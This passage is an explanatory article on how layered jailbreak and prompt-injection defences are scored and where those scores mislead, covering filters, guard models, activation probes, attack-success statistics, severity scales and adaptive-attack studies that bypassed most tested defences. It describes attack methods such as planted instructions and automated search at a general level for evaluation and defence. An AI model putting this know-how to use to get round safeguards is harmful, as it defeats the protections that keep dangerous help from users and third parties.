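# Limitations of layered jailbreak defences: adaptive attackers, overlapping test data and performance on real traffic

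## What a layered jailbreak defence is and how it is scored

A layered jailbreak defence puts several safeguards, called layers, around one language model, the kind of AI system behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers train these models to refuse some kinds of help, such as with making chemical weapons or breaking into computer networks. A jailbreak is an input that gets the user that help anyway. Training alone does not prevent jailbreaks, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, says in *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* that no AI system on the market has a perfectly robust defence. Developers therefore add checks before, inside and after the model. Any layer can stop a request or an answer by itself.

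Developers tend to sum up the protection in one number, the share of attacks that get through. That number can be very small and correct but still be a poor guide to how well the defence works after release, because it depends on which attacks the testers tried, where they got them and how they counted.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

The US standards agency NIST (2025) separates the two main attacks on a model's instructions by who carries them out. In a jailbreak, the user types in the attack. In a prompt injection (in full, indirect prompt injection), someone else plants instructions in an email, web page or document that the model will later read, and the user is often the victim. For example, a single planted email might cause an assistant with mailbox access to forward private mail to a stranger.

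Sources disagree on whether jailbreaking is a form of prompt injection. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (Luo and Han, 2026) treats it as one. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the software developer Simon Willison called the same classification a mistake when he found it in an earlier NIST edition. A published figure for "prompt injection" therefore may or may not include jailbreaks.

Both attacks reach the model in the same form. A language model receives its instructions and the material it works on as one stream of text, so hostile text from any source can pass for an instruction. A classifier that inspects this text or the model's answer can look for either attack, and NIST notes that developers have designed many detectors for both. Some defences still differ. A developer can close a jailbreaker's account but cannot do this to the author of a poisoned web page, and has to screen fetched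 documents as well as what the user types.

### A request on its way through the layers

Suppose that a user asks how to make a nerve agent and words the question so as to disguise it.

The first layer is an input filter, a test on the text that takes little compute. It might be a list of forbidden words or a likelihood filter, which measures how improbable a string of words is and blocks the near-gibberish that automated attack software often appends to a request. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) recommends that the filter also decode common encodings and consider earlier turns of the conversation, since a user can spread a harmful request over several messages. It treats text filters as only one component of a defence, because obfuscation or indirect phrasing often defeats them.

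If the request passes, a guard model examines it. This is a separate language model trained to classify requests or answers as allowed or not, so it can respond to what a request means as well as to its wording. The input guards that Luo and Han tested range from 86 million to 20 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model), and the larger ones are expensive to run on every message.

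The request now reaches the protected model, and the next layer works inside it. At each token, a word or piece of a word, the model computes long lists of numbers, its activations. An activation probe is a small classifier that reads those numbers rather than the text. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, use the simplest sort, a linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability of harm:

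*p* = σ(*w* · *a* + *b*)

Here *a* is the list of activations, *w* and *b* are the learned numbers, and σ is a function that maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. The researchers smooth the score over neighbouring tokens so that one odd token does not cause a whole conversation to be flagged. The probe needs very little extra computation because the model has already computed the activations. The researchers estimate that it takes about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

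The model's own training is also a layer, because it may lead the model to refuse. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that its Astra model refuses 91.5% of the requests in a set of jailbreak tests on hacking, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. That leaves about one request in twelve for the other layers.

If the model does answer, an output classifier checks the text as the model writes it and can stop it midway. Some output classifiers judge only the answer. Cunningham and colleagues found that attackers got past these by having the model disguise its answers, and they built a replacement that judges each part of the answer together with the request.

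The last layer is a review of the logs after the user has received the answer, so it cannot block that answer. However, it can use stronger classifiers than live blocking because it is not subject to the same limits on delay and computing cost, according to Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025). The developer can then use the findings to ban an account or fix the weakness.

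Products use different combinations of these layers. OpenAI lists trained refusals, system-level classifiers and offline detection, and it added activation classifiers with GPT-5.6. Luo and Han also tested layers that rewrite the user's prompt to make it safer, rather than blocking anything.

### Success rates, false alarms and the threshold

The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that obtain the forbidden result. If testers make 1,000 attempts and 30 work, the rate is 3%. Some papers average over every try, while others count a forbidden goal as reached if any one of several tries succeeds. The second figure rises with the number of tries, even if the attack itself is no better, so a success rate means little unless the number of tries is also given. Luo and Han put 100 undisguised harmful requests to Vicuna, an early open model. It complied with 58 of them within 5 tries,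 83 within 15, 94 within 36 and 98 within 80.

Two other rates can describe a single layer or the whole defence. The detection rate is the share of attacks it flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless inputs it flags. A false positive usually leads to a false refusal, where a harmless request gets no answer. An over-cautious model can also refuse harmless requests that no filter has flagged.

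Most classifiers return a score, and the developer picks a threshold above which the system blocks the input. The table below shows how a hypothetical guard model performs at four thresholds on 1,000 attacks and 1,000 harmless requests.

| Threshold | Attacks missed | Detection rate | Harmless requests flagged | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 30 | 97% | 60 | 6% |
| 0.4 | 60 | 94% | 20 | 2% |
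| 0.6 | 100 | 90% | 4 | 0.4% |
| 0.8 | 250 | 75% | 1 | 0.1% |

Every row uses the same guard model. Lowering its threshold from 0.6 to 0.2 stops 70 more attacks but also turns away 56 more harmless requests. A detection rate is therefore of little use without its false-positive rate, since a classifier could detect every attack by blocking every request. To compare classifiers fairly, Cunningham and colleagues set each one's threshold so that it refuses 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, and then compare how many attacks get past.

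OpenAI described this trade-off in the system card for GPT-5.6, the safety document released with the model. The model's safeguards against hacking block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of previous models, but they can also get in the way of harmless users, so the company lets them retry on a less capable model. A developer can reduce the trade-off by responding to a flag with something milder than a refusal. In the later systems of Cunningham and colleagues, a first classifier that uses little compute passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger one, so the first one can have a low threshold without inconveniencing many users.

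### The case for layering

The argument for a second layer needs very little. An attack gets through two layers only if both miss it, so

share missed by both = share missed by the first × share of those that the second also misses.

The last factor cannot exceed 1, so if the attacks and thresholds stay fixed, adding a second layer never lets more attacks through than the first layer did alone. Even a weak second layer helps if it stops any attack that the first one misses.

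Different layers stop different kinds of prompts. In the tests reported in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), a likelihood filter blocked every prompt that carried an all-purpose attack suffix but none of a hundred fluent prompts. A guard model blocked 96% to 98% of each class of attack. A probe in the middle of the first protected model blocked 89% of plain harmful requests and none of the fluent prompts, while the same kind of probe in a second model blocked 49% of the fluent ones. Extra layers don't always help. On the first model, neither the filter nor the probe would have stopped any of the fluent prompts that got past the guard model.

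Luo and Han measured whole combinations of guards, using five kinds of attack on Vicuna and GPT-3.5. Single input guards cut the attack success rate by between 19% and 80%. A pair of input guards cut it by 82%, a pair of output guards by 84%, and all four together by 94.6%. When the researchers moved the four guards to two newer models, the defence rejected 7% to 8% of 250 harmless prompts from XSTest, none of which the models had rejected without the guards. XSTest prompts are deliberately close to the line between allowed and forbidden, so the defence would presumably reject a smaller share of ordinary requests. The reductions in attack success may also be overstated, because Luo and Han chose attacks that succeeded against undefended models and may have left out those that would work best against guards.

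Layers of different kinds seem to work better together than layers of the same kind. Cunningham and colleagues found that an activation probe and a small text classifier together stopped more attacks than either alone, and that pairing two text classifiers helped much less. They used the test data to choose each layer's weight, which slightly inflates the result, though equal weights did nearly as well.

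False alarms also accumulate across layers. If any layer can block a request, the defence flags at least as many harmless requests as the layer with the most false alarms, and possibly as many as all the layers' false alarms combined. The argument above shows that a second layer cannot hurt detection, but not how much it helps. NIST cautions that a detector may fail on the same inputs as the model it monitors, which would limit the benefit.

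### The example defence

Consider an invented product, the example defence, with an input filter, a guard model and an output classifier around one language model. Its authors take a public benchmark of 1,000 attacks, all of which work on the bare model, and test each layer by itself. The input filter misses 20% of the attacks. The guard model, at the 0.6 threshold in the table above, misses 10%, and the output classifier also misses 10%. The authors multiply:

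0.20 × 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.002, or 0.2%.

*Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) multiplies the attack success rate against the model by the share of attacks that its detector misses, and takes the product as the probability that an attack both works and escapes detection.

The example defence's developers then check this by running all 1,000 attacks against the complete system, and 2 succeed, which is again 0.2%. They also run the benchmark's harmless prompts, and the defence blocks 1% of them. They report both figures and conclude that the defence stops 99.8% of jailbreaks.

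The arithmetic is correct and nothing has been hidden, but the 0.2% describes 1,000 particular prompts, and the conclusion is about jailbreaks in general. That conclusion depends on four assumptions. The first is that attackers will keep using the benchmark's methods even when they have a new defence to experiment on. The second is that the layers miss different attacks. Multiplying their miss rates assumes that an attack that gets past the input filter is no harder than any other for the guard model to catch, and two successes in one benchmark don't show whether that holds for attacks from elsewhere. The third is that the test data were new to the defence, although anyone training a guard model could have downloaded a public benchmark. The fourth is that real traffic resembles the benchmark in both its harmless requests and its attacks.

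## Deciding what counts as a failure of the defence

The developers of the example defence counted 2 successful attacks in 1,000 without first defining a success. Before testing, designers need to specify what the attacker knows about the defence, what access the attacker has, how many attempts and how much money the attacker may spend, and what the attacker must obtain to succeed. Security researchers call this description a threat model. Two teams can test the same defence honestly and publish attack success rates that differ by a factor of twenty because they chose different threat models.

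### What the attacker knows and can reach

In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works, as long as the key is secret. Security researchers now apply Kerckhoffs's principle to other defences by assuming that the attacker knows the design. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language model safeguards, so that a test measures the strength of the defence and not the limitations of the attacker.

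For the example defence, this means assuming that the attacker knows about the input filter, the guard model and the output classifier, and roughly what each one looks for. This is reasonable because designs are hard to hide. Developers publish papers about their safeguards, employees change jobs, and anyone with an account can see which requests the system blocks. A developer may also need months to replace a leaked design, compared with minutes for a leaked key.

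Tests that follow this principle overestimate how often ordinary attackers succeed, because many such attackers know nothing about the layers they face. A developer who wants to estimate that rate can run a separate test with uninformed attackers, as long as the developer describes those attackers when publishing the result.

Knowing a design is different from having access to the system. Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels of access:

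| Access | What the attacker can see |
|---|---|
| Full access ("white box") | The model's structure, parameters and internal states, and how a small change to the input would change any of its internal or output values |
| Scores only | The model's output scores, such as the probability it gives to each possible next word |
| Answers only | The final text or decision |

Users of a commercial chatbot normally get only its answers. Someone who downloads an open-weight model, whose parameters the developer has published, has full access to it and can run it without any of the developer's filters.

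An attacker's access can also differ between the layers of one defence. If anyone can download the example defence's guard model, an attacker can study that layer with full access while getting only answers from the complete system. Describing the attacker as having "answers only" would then be wrong about one of the three layers.

### Attempts, time and money

Nasr and colleagues give their attacker a large computing budget because they want to know whether a defence works, not how hard it is to break. Some defences, like ciphers, rely on the attacker lacking enough computing power. But breaking a cipher would take more computation than current technology can deliver, and they do not put a defence in that class if a cluster of ordinary graphics processors can overcome it in 24 hours.

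Every defence probably fails, though, if there is no limit on the attacker's effort. The newsletter Resilient Cyber, in *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, reports a proof by Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at NIST, that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. If that is right, every product can be broken, and it is more useful to ask how much effort it takes to break each one.

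The AI security nonprofit FAR.AI compares models in this way. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that its testers spent roughly $58 per universal jailbreak found in xAI's Grok 4.5 and $278 per universal jailbreak found in Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. A universal jailbreak is one attack strategy that works across many forbidden requests. The same search found none in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol or Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, so FAR.AI puts the cost for those two above $14,200. Attacks assembled with expert guidance succeeded more often than random ones. On Grok 4.5, 500 expert-guided attacks yielded 385 universal jailbreaks, while 1,000 randomly assembled attacks yielded 63.

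These costs depend on the testers' methods, which here combined publicly documented techniques. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* mentions a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. Other testers measure effort in hours. The think tank CNAS (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, within six hours of starting to test it.

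A failure rate also depends on how many attempts it covers. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests on AI models, puts the chance that a model's safeguards against chemical misuse break within one attempt at 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. For prompt injection, the same tracker counts a model as compromised if any of 15 attacks works, and iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports a rate of 2.3% for Gemini 4 Argon. If attempts were independent, a rate of 5.7% for one attempt would become 59% for fifteen. Converting the two figures to the same number of attempts would still not make them comparable, because they concern different attacks on different models.

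### Prompts, tasks and universal jailbreaks

Testers can count a failure whenever the model answers a forbidden prompt, whenever an attacker accomplishes a forbidden task, or only when they find a universal jailbreak. This choice can change the reported failure rate more than most improvements to a defence would.

Suppose the example defence's benchmark has 50 forbidden tasks, the testers try the same 20 attack strategies on each, and every successful answer contains everything its task requires. FAR.AI calls an attack universal when it succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a risk domain, such as biological weapons or hacking. If the 50 tasks form one domain, a universal jailbreak must work on at least 38 of them. The table shows the example defence's result and two others the same test might have produced.

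| Result of the 1,000 attacks | Prompts answered | Tasks accomplished at least once | Universal jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 successes, on different tasks | 0.2% | 4% | 0 of 20 strategies |
| 38 successes, all from one strategy | 3.8% | 76% | 1 of 20 strategies |
| 38 successes, from many strategies, on 10 tasks | 3.8% | 20% | 0 of 20 strategies |

The example defence's developers could truthfully report a failure rate of 0.2% or 4%, or report no universal jailbreaks. The per-prompt rate is also the same whether 38 successes come from one strategy or are scattered over 10 tasks. In the first case, an attacker has to learn only that strategy to obtain most of what the defence protects, and can then pass it on to others. In the second, no strategy in the test succeeded on the other 40 tasks.

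Real tasks often take several answers, which can make the success rate per task lower than the rate per prompt. If a task takes five answers and an attack gets each one half the time, a single attempt at all five succeeds about 3% of the time, although an attacker who can retry each one will do much better. Anthropic notes that when causing harm takes several steps, a broad technique is more likely than a narrow one to cover them all.

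Counting only universal jailbreaks would leave out some serious failures. The three-quarters threshold is a convention, and a strategy that works on 70% of requests would not count. AI Frontiers traces the US government's 2026 suspension of Claude Fable 5 to an alleged narrow jailbreak for hacking, which would not count either. A developer can avoid this problem by publishing the result for every combination of task and strategy, so that readers can calculate all three rates.

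### Grading the answers

Someone then has to decide which answers count as successful attacks. The easiest method is a proxy, such as checking whether the answer contains a stock refusal phrase. But an answer that doesn't refuse may not help the attacker. A model can sound compliant and still give wrong chemistry, or repeat what any encyclopedia contains. It can also begin with an apology and then give the forbidden help in full.

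A grader who reads the whole answer and gives one overall verdict can avoid these mistakes, but may still judge a long, confident answer full of technical terms to be harmful when it would be useless to anyone who tried to follow it. Rubrics reduce this risk by listing what a harmful answer would have to contain. Scale AI's *Fortress*, a benchmark of about a thousand adversarial prompts written by experts, has a separate rubric for each prompt, which a panel of language models applies. Scale AI considers this more reliable than general rubrics or keyword checks.

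*JADES* (2025) describes a grader that marks answers point by point, as people mark exams. Language-model agents split a harmful question into sub-questions that cover its key points, check whether the answer addresses each one, and combine the results into an overall score. An answer that discusses the subject impressively but omits the essential steps therefore gets a low score. But an answer can address a sub-question incorrectly, and a language model that lacks the relevant knowledge may accept an invented procedure.

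Human experts are more likely to notice that a procedure is invented, but they are slow and expensive, and even they can't test a nerve agent recipe by following it. Nasr and colleagues checked every successful attack by hand to make sure it had not merely exploited a weakness in their scoring. Such checks matter most when software searches for attacks by trying to raise a grader's score, because the search can exploit the grader's mistakes as easily as weaknesses in the defence.

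Grading errors also distort the reported success rate more as the true rate falls. Suppose that 1,000 attacks on another system each draw an answer, that 2 of the answers are truly harmful, and that a language model grades them all. If it wrongly marks 1% of the harmless answers as harmful, it adds about 10 false successes to the 2 real ones, and the reported rate rises from 0.2% to 1.2%. People can correct this by rereading the dozen answers marked as harmful. Finding real successes that the grader missed is harder, because someone has to read at least a random sample of the nearly 1,000 answers marked as harmless. The grader could easily miss a disguised answer, which Cunningham and colleagues found attackers using against output classifiers. Defences that block requests are easier to grade, since a blocked request leaves no answer to misjudge.

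Testers also need a rule for answers that look harmful but are useless to the attacker. The layers that should have stopped such an answer still failed, even though the attack did not succeed, and the same prompt might get a useful answer from a more capable model. It makes sense to record these answers separately from successful attacks.

### Rating how much a jailbreak matters

A success rate counts every successful jailbreak equally, even if every attempt is graded correctly. Two scales from 2026 rate the severity of a single jailbreak, but they cover only help with hacking. Anthropic published an early draft of its Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale in July. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded in 2023 by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, later released version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework. Kumari reports in *Explained* that the Forum plans to test the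 framework on different jailbreaks and has invited comments until 21 December 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, the Forum advises against relying on the framework in the meantime.

| | Anthropic's CJS scale | The Forum's framework |
|---|---|---|
| How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Capability gain | Capability gain |
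| How many kinds of attack it helps with | Breadth of capability gain | Capability scope |
| How little effort and skill it takes to use | Ease of weaponization | Ease of deployment |
| How easily an attacker can find it | Discoverability | Ease of discovery |
| How the scores combine | The four scores add up to an initial level from CJS-0 to CJS-4 | Each score runs from 0 to 3; the first two measure severity and the last two likelihood, and their total gives a rating from low to critical |
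| What limits the total | With no capability gain the level is CJS-0; reviewers may raise an initial level but not lower it | Capability gain acts as both a floor and a ceiling |

Anthropic intends each CJS level to be several times more serious than the one below. Its examples, as described in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026), include a publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safety behaviour across many hacking tasks (CJS-4) and a basic database attack of the kind found in common tutorials (CJS-0). If these were the two attacks that got past the example defence, the 0.2% figure would describe both poorly.

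The scales are very similar, and Tom's Hardware suggests that Anthropic may have helped write the Forum's version, but could not confirm it. They define the top score for capability gain differently. Anthropic gives its top score of 4 to a jailbreak that produces work at the level of a domain expert, or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if misused. According to Tom's Hardware, the Forum gives its top score of 3 when the jailbroken model performs about as well as it would without safeguards. Anthropic also lowers the score if a jailbreak produces many outputs and only some work, because the attacker then needs the expertise to pick out the working ones.

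Both scales measure capability gain against the tools available at the time. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw then, when no other tool could, would have been severe. The same behaviour today rates CJS-0, because every scanner detects the flaw. A rating therefore needs a date, because it can fall or rise while the defence stays the same. It can rise, for example, when a technique that a trusted reporter had kept confidential becomes public, because Anthropic then raises its discoverability score from 0 to full marks.

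Adding up scores still requires judgement. Someone has to decide which existing tools to compare with, how much a jailbreak would speed up an expert, and how hard it would be for others to discover. Reviewers using Anthropic's scale can also raise the level at their discretion, for instance if the jailbreak has revealed a critical flaw in widely deployed software, if no fix is likely soon, or if combining it with other known weaknesses makes it worse. This discretion is useful because a sum can give the same level to a powerful technique that takes months to find and a modest one that anyone can look up.

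Neither scale has a score for what the model is connected to. Resilient Cyber argues that jailbreaking a customer service chatbot is an entirely different risk from using the same jailbreak on a model that can act autonomously on a company's production systems. The newsletter cites CVSS, the standard severity score for software flaws, which organisations used for years to decide what to fix first although it does not measure whether anyone is exploiting a flaw. It also doubts that companies should own the scale that rates failures of their own products, and would prefer an independent standards body. This objection applies to the Forum's framework as well as to Anthropic's. The newsletter's author is a founding member of one candidate for that role, the AI scoring project at the security organisation OWASP.

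### What 2 successes in 1,000 can support

Even if the example defence's developers have settled all these questions and both successes are real, their 0.2% rests on only two events. Another 1,000 attacks from the same source might produce none, or five. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true rates that fit the result reasonably well. If the true rate were at the lower end, there would be a 2.5% chance of two or more successes, and if it were at the upper end, there would be a 2.5% chance of two or fewer. For 2 successes in 1,000, the interval runs from about 0.024% to 0.72%, so the true rate could be more than three times the published one.

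The interval accounts only for random sampling error. It is valid for attacks drawn independently from the same source as the benchmark, and does not cover methods missing from that source. If the 1,000 attacks are 20 strategies each applied to 50 tasks, the interval is too narrow even for that source, because a strategy that works on one task is more likely to work on others. The sample size for universal jailbreaks is then 20, and finding none among 20 strategies is consistent, at 95% confidence, with up to 14% of the strategies in that source being universal.

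An attacker can also try more than once. If each attempt has a 0.2% chance of success and the attempts are independent, all *n* attempts fail with probability 0.998ⁿ, so

chance of at least one success = 1 − 0.998ⁿ.

If each attempt has a 0.2% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts is 86.5%, and it passes one half at the 347th attempt. Because the 0.2% is uncertain, the chance over 1,000 attempts could be anywhere from about 21%, using the lower end of the interval, to about 99.9%, using the upper end.

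The formula assumes that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, but real attempts are not. Suppose that 2% of attempts succeed for one forbidden task in ten, and none succeed for the other nine. The average success rate is still 0.2% per attempt. An attacker who wants one of the vulnerable tasks will almost certainly succeed within 1,000 attempts, so if attackers choose their tasks at random, 10% of them succeed, not 86.5%. A developer who closes accounts after repeated flags may lower the figure further by stopping attackers long before their thousandth attempt.

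Attempts also depend on each other in ways that favour the attacker. Each refusal gives some information about what the defence blocks, so a person who uses it may have better odds on the fiftieth attempt than on the first. According to iAfrica, Gray Swan's tracker showed that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure.

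## Testing with attackers who adapt to the defence

The example defence's 0.2% comes from a static test, which uses a fixed list of attacks collected before the defence existed or without regard to it. When the defence blocked a prompt, the developers moved on to the next one. A real attacker would look at the refusal, change something and try again. An attacker who changes method in response to the defence is called an adaptive attacker.

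Public attacks also become less effective with age, because developers patch them. FAR.AI says in *AI Security Leaderboard* that it expected word-for-word copies of public prompts to do poorly for this reason, so its testers kept the ideas behind them and wrote new versions. When attacks from an old list rarely succeed, a static test can't show whether the defence recognises harmful requests however people word them or recognises only those particular prompts.

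Static tests take little effort to run, though, and make a good first screen. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) used only attacks already in public circulation, on the grounds that a defence that fails against these cannot be called robust against adaptive ones. If a defence fails a static test, its developer can fix it before running adaptive tests, which are still needed once it passes.

### The precedent from adversarial images

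Researchers who work on image classifiers met this problem years earlier. An adversarial image is a picture with changes, often too small for a person to notice, that make a classifier give the wrong label. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) recounts that many published defences had high reported robustness against fixed attacks but failed when other researchers adapted the attacks to them. In 2020 Florian Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen more defences. The developers of those thirteen had already run their own adaptive tests, so an adaptive test is not enough if its attacker is weak.

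According to Nasr and colleagues, image classifiers trained on a fixed collection of adversarial images quickly failed against new ones. Training gave some protection when the developer kept generating fresh attacks against the classifier throughout, but only against the kind of attack used in training.

Testing was also easier for image models than it is for language models. Simple programs that needed little computation found adversarial images more reliably than any person could, so a researcher could test a defence just by running code. Comparable programs for attacking language models are slow and need much more computation, and skilled people routinely do better. A convincing test of a jailbreak defence therefore needs human attackers as well as software.

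### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, reported adaptive attacks on 12 recent defences. The original tests of most of these defences had found attack success rates near zero. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

| Family | How the defence is meant to work | Success of the adaptive attacks |
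|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Extra instructions remind the model of its task or tell it which text to trust | Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, above 95%; RPO, 98% |
| Training | The developer trains the model on examples of attacks | Circuit Breakers and StruQ, 100%; MetaSecAlign, 96% |
| Filtering | A separate classifier flags suspicious text | PromptGuard, 94%; Protect AI and Model Armor, 90%; PIGuard, 71% |
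| Secret knowledge | A hidden check reveals whether planted text has changed the model's behaviour | MELON, 95%; Data Sentinel, above 80% |

All the automated attacks repeatedly propose inputs, score the results and use the most promising candidates to propose new ones. The researchers did this in three ways. A gradient-based attack uses the model's internal values to work out which small changes to the text would help. The researchers consider this method unreliable for language models and used it against only one defence. In a reinforcement-learning attack, a second language model writes the attacks and is trained to write more of the kind that score well. This attacking model also received the part of each defence's paper that explains the method. In a search-based attack, one language model rewrites the best earlier attempts and another rates from 1 to 10 how close each new attempt came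 to succeeding. The search could query the defended system up to 800 times for each scenario.

Most of the tests used AgentDojo, a simulated workplace in which an AI agent uses software tools to handle email, chat and travel bookings. An attack succeeds if text planted in that material gets the agent to do something the attacker wants. AgentDojo's own fixed attacks succeeded as rarely as 1% of the time against the prompting defences and 2% against MetaSecAlign.

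Two of the runs show that a test's result can depend on how much time and information the attacker has. Against Data Sentinel, the reinforcement-learning attack failed every time at first. It then found a few inputs that partly worked and quickly refined them into one that exploited the details of the defence. A tester who had stopped early would have reported that Data Sentinel withstood the attack. Against MELON on Llama 3.3, the search attack succeeded 76% of the time without a description of the defence and 95% with one.

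The researchers also ran a competition with more than 500 participants, 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. Participants wrote text for AgentDojo, watched the agent respond and revised it. They beat every challenge without being told which defences were in place, or whether there were any. At least one participant succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that the participants and the automated search both attempted, while the search succeeded in 69% of them.

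That comparison favours the participants, because up to several hundred people attempted each scenario and the search had a single run. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the search beat the other two. The search results varied a lot from run to run, so several independent runs would probably have raised the search's score.

Most submissions failed. In the MELON challenge, no more than 2.4% of submissions succeeded on any of the six protected models. That figure describes the average attempt, but it matters more to a developer that somebody eventually got past the defence.

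### What the 1% and the 95% compare

The study's most quoted contrast, between attack success rates of 1% under static attack and above 95% under adaptive attack, needs some explanation. Nasr and colleagues tested several of the defences on four models. The table gives some of their results, with the success rate of the static attack first and that of the adaptive search second.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 Mini | Llama 3.3 70B | MetaSecAlign 70B |
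|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% → 100% | 0% → 75% | 35% → 100% | 5% → 96% |
| Spotlighting | 28% → 99% | 0% → 47% | 28% → 99% | 1% → 99% |
| PIGuard | 0% → 71% | 0% → 49% | 1% → 61% | 0% → 64% |
| MELON | 0% → 89% | 0% → 71% | 23% → 95% | 0% → 84% |

The 1% success rate comes from using Spotlighting on MetaSecAlign, a version of Llama already trained to resist planted instructions. Without Spotlighting, the fixed attack succeeded against that model only 5% of the time. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, Spotlighting lowered the fixed attack's success rate only from 30% to 28%. Spotlighting therefore had little effect even on the fixed attack, and the 1% is mostly due to the model.

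The problem is clearer with GPT-5 Mini, where the fixed attack never worked, with or without a defence. A static test on that model would give any defence a perfect score, even one that did nothing. The adaptive search, however, succeeded 75% of the time against the bare model and 47% of the time with Spotlighting. The researchers conclude that prompting defences add no robustness. That conclusion fits the other three models better than GPT-5 Mini, but a single run of a search whose results vary is weak evidence either way.

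PIGuard lowered the search's success rate the most, but it also reduced the share of ordinary tasks that Gemini 2.5 Pro completed from 74% to 39%. The researchers doubt that filters would keep their small advantage if developers tuned them to an acceptable false-positive rate.

### How far the result reaches

The study tested ten of the 12 defences, including all four filters, against prompt injections. It tested only RPO and Circuit Breakers against jailbreaks, although people often cite it as evidence about jailbreaks. Three of the filters are small classifiers built on BERT, a language model from 2018, and the search had access to their confidence scores, which a product would normally hide. The results are therefore only indirect evidence about how well a large guard model would do against jailbreakers who see only its decisions.

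The success rates aren't comparable between defences either, so PIGuard's 71% and StruQ's 100% don't show that PIGuard is the better defence. The researchers used each defence's original benchmark where they could and chose the attack they thought most likely to work. An attack on StruQ succeeded if it got the model to print a set phrase, while an attack on Circuit Breakers had to get the model to help with a harmful request.

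Nasr and colleagues also left a class of defences out of the automated tests. With these defences, the agent plans its actions before it reads any untrusted text, so planted instructions can't change the plan. The automated search would have been certain to fail against them in most of the chosen scenarios. Such defences suit only some tasks and make an agent less useful, but without them the 12 defences tested are not a fair sample of everything a developer could build.

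Finally, the researchers attacked each defence alone. The MetaSecAlign column comes closest to layering, since it combines a specially trained model with another defence. The search still succeeded at least 64% of the time. This result is weak evidence about the example defence, because its three layers inspect different things.

Other researchers have reached similar results with other defences. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) reports that a March 2025 study by Zhan and colleagues bypassed all eight agent defences it tested, with attack success rates above 50%.

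### Attackers with limited means

One objection is that most real attackers lack the computing power of an AI laboratory and the help of 500 competitors. They run out of money or patience, or lose their accounts. A defence that fails only against an attacker with unlimited resources may stop nearly everyone who tries.

Nasr and colleagues deliberately ignored cost, but their query counts suggest that many of their attacks didn't need a large budget. Counting only the scenarios where the search succeeded, the median was 13 to 110 queries, depending on the defence and the model. Most runs stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries. A hobbyist could send a hundred queries if their account stayed open.

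Ma and colleagues tested defences against weaker attackers. They call the work of Nasr and colleagues a valuable worst-case test, but say it is hard to repeat because people often helped to generate the attacks. Their own attacker is a program that isn't told which defence is in use, gets feedback only on whether an attack worked, and has a small number of tries. Five of the ten defences they tested had kept the success rate of fixed attacks close to zero on the model GPT-4o mini. The program got past every one of these except Progent, which restricts the actions an agent may take and doesn't try to recognise attacks. PIGuard, which had blocked every fixed attack on that model, let through 28% of the program's attacks.

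Fixed attacks on PIGuard succeeded 0% of the time, a lightweight adaptive program 28%, and a larger search up to 71%. These tests used different models, so the attacker's strength probably doesn't explain the whole difference. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports a further test, on the small model Qwen3-4B, in which PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign all did well against fixed attacks, but adaptive attacks on this group succeeded up to 50% of the time.

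A limit on attempts matters less when the attacker knows how the defence works. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) studied agents that browse the web for a user and meet a deceptive pop-up. The attacker knew how each defence made its decisions but couldn't see its parameters, and had at most ten rounds to revise the pop-up. The attacks succeeded about 92% of the time on average across 21 combinations of agent type and defence. For defences that raise an alarm, the researchers counted an attack as successful only if the agent completed the harmful action before the first alarm. Some of the successful attacks also worked unchanged on other agents.

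Some defences do withstand adaptive attacks. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) used an automated attacker that tried to extract secrets from a model over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only one that held used ordinary program code to check each answer before it reached the user, and it leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. This task was probably easier than the example defence's, because the developer knew exactly which secrets to look for, whereas an output classifier has no list of every answer that could help with chemical weapons.

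### What FAR.AI's prices measure

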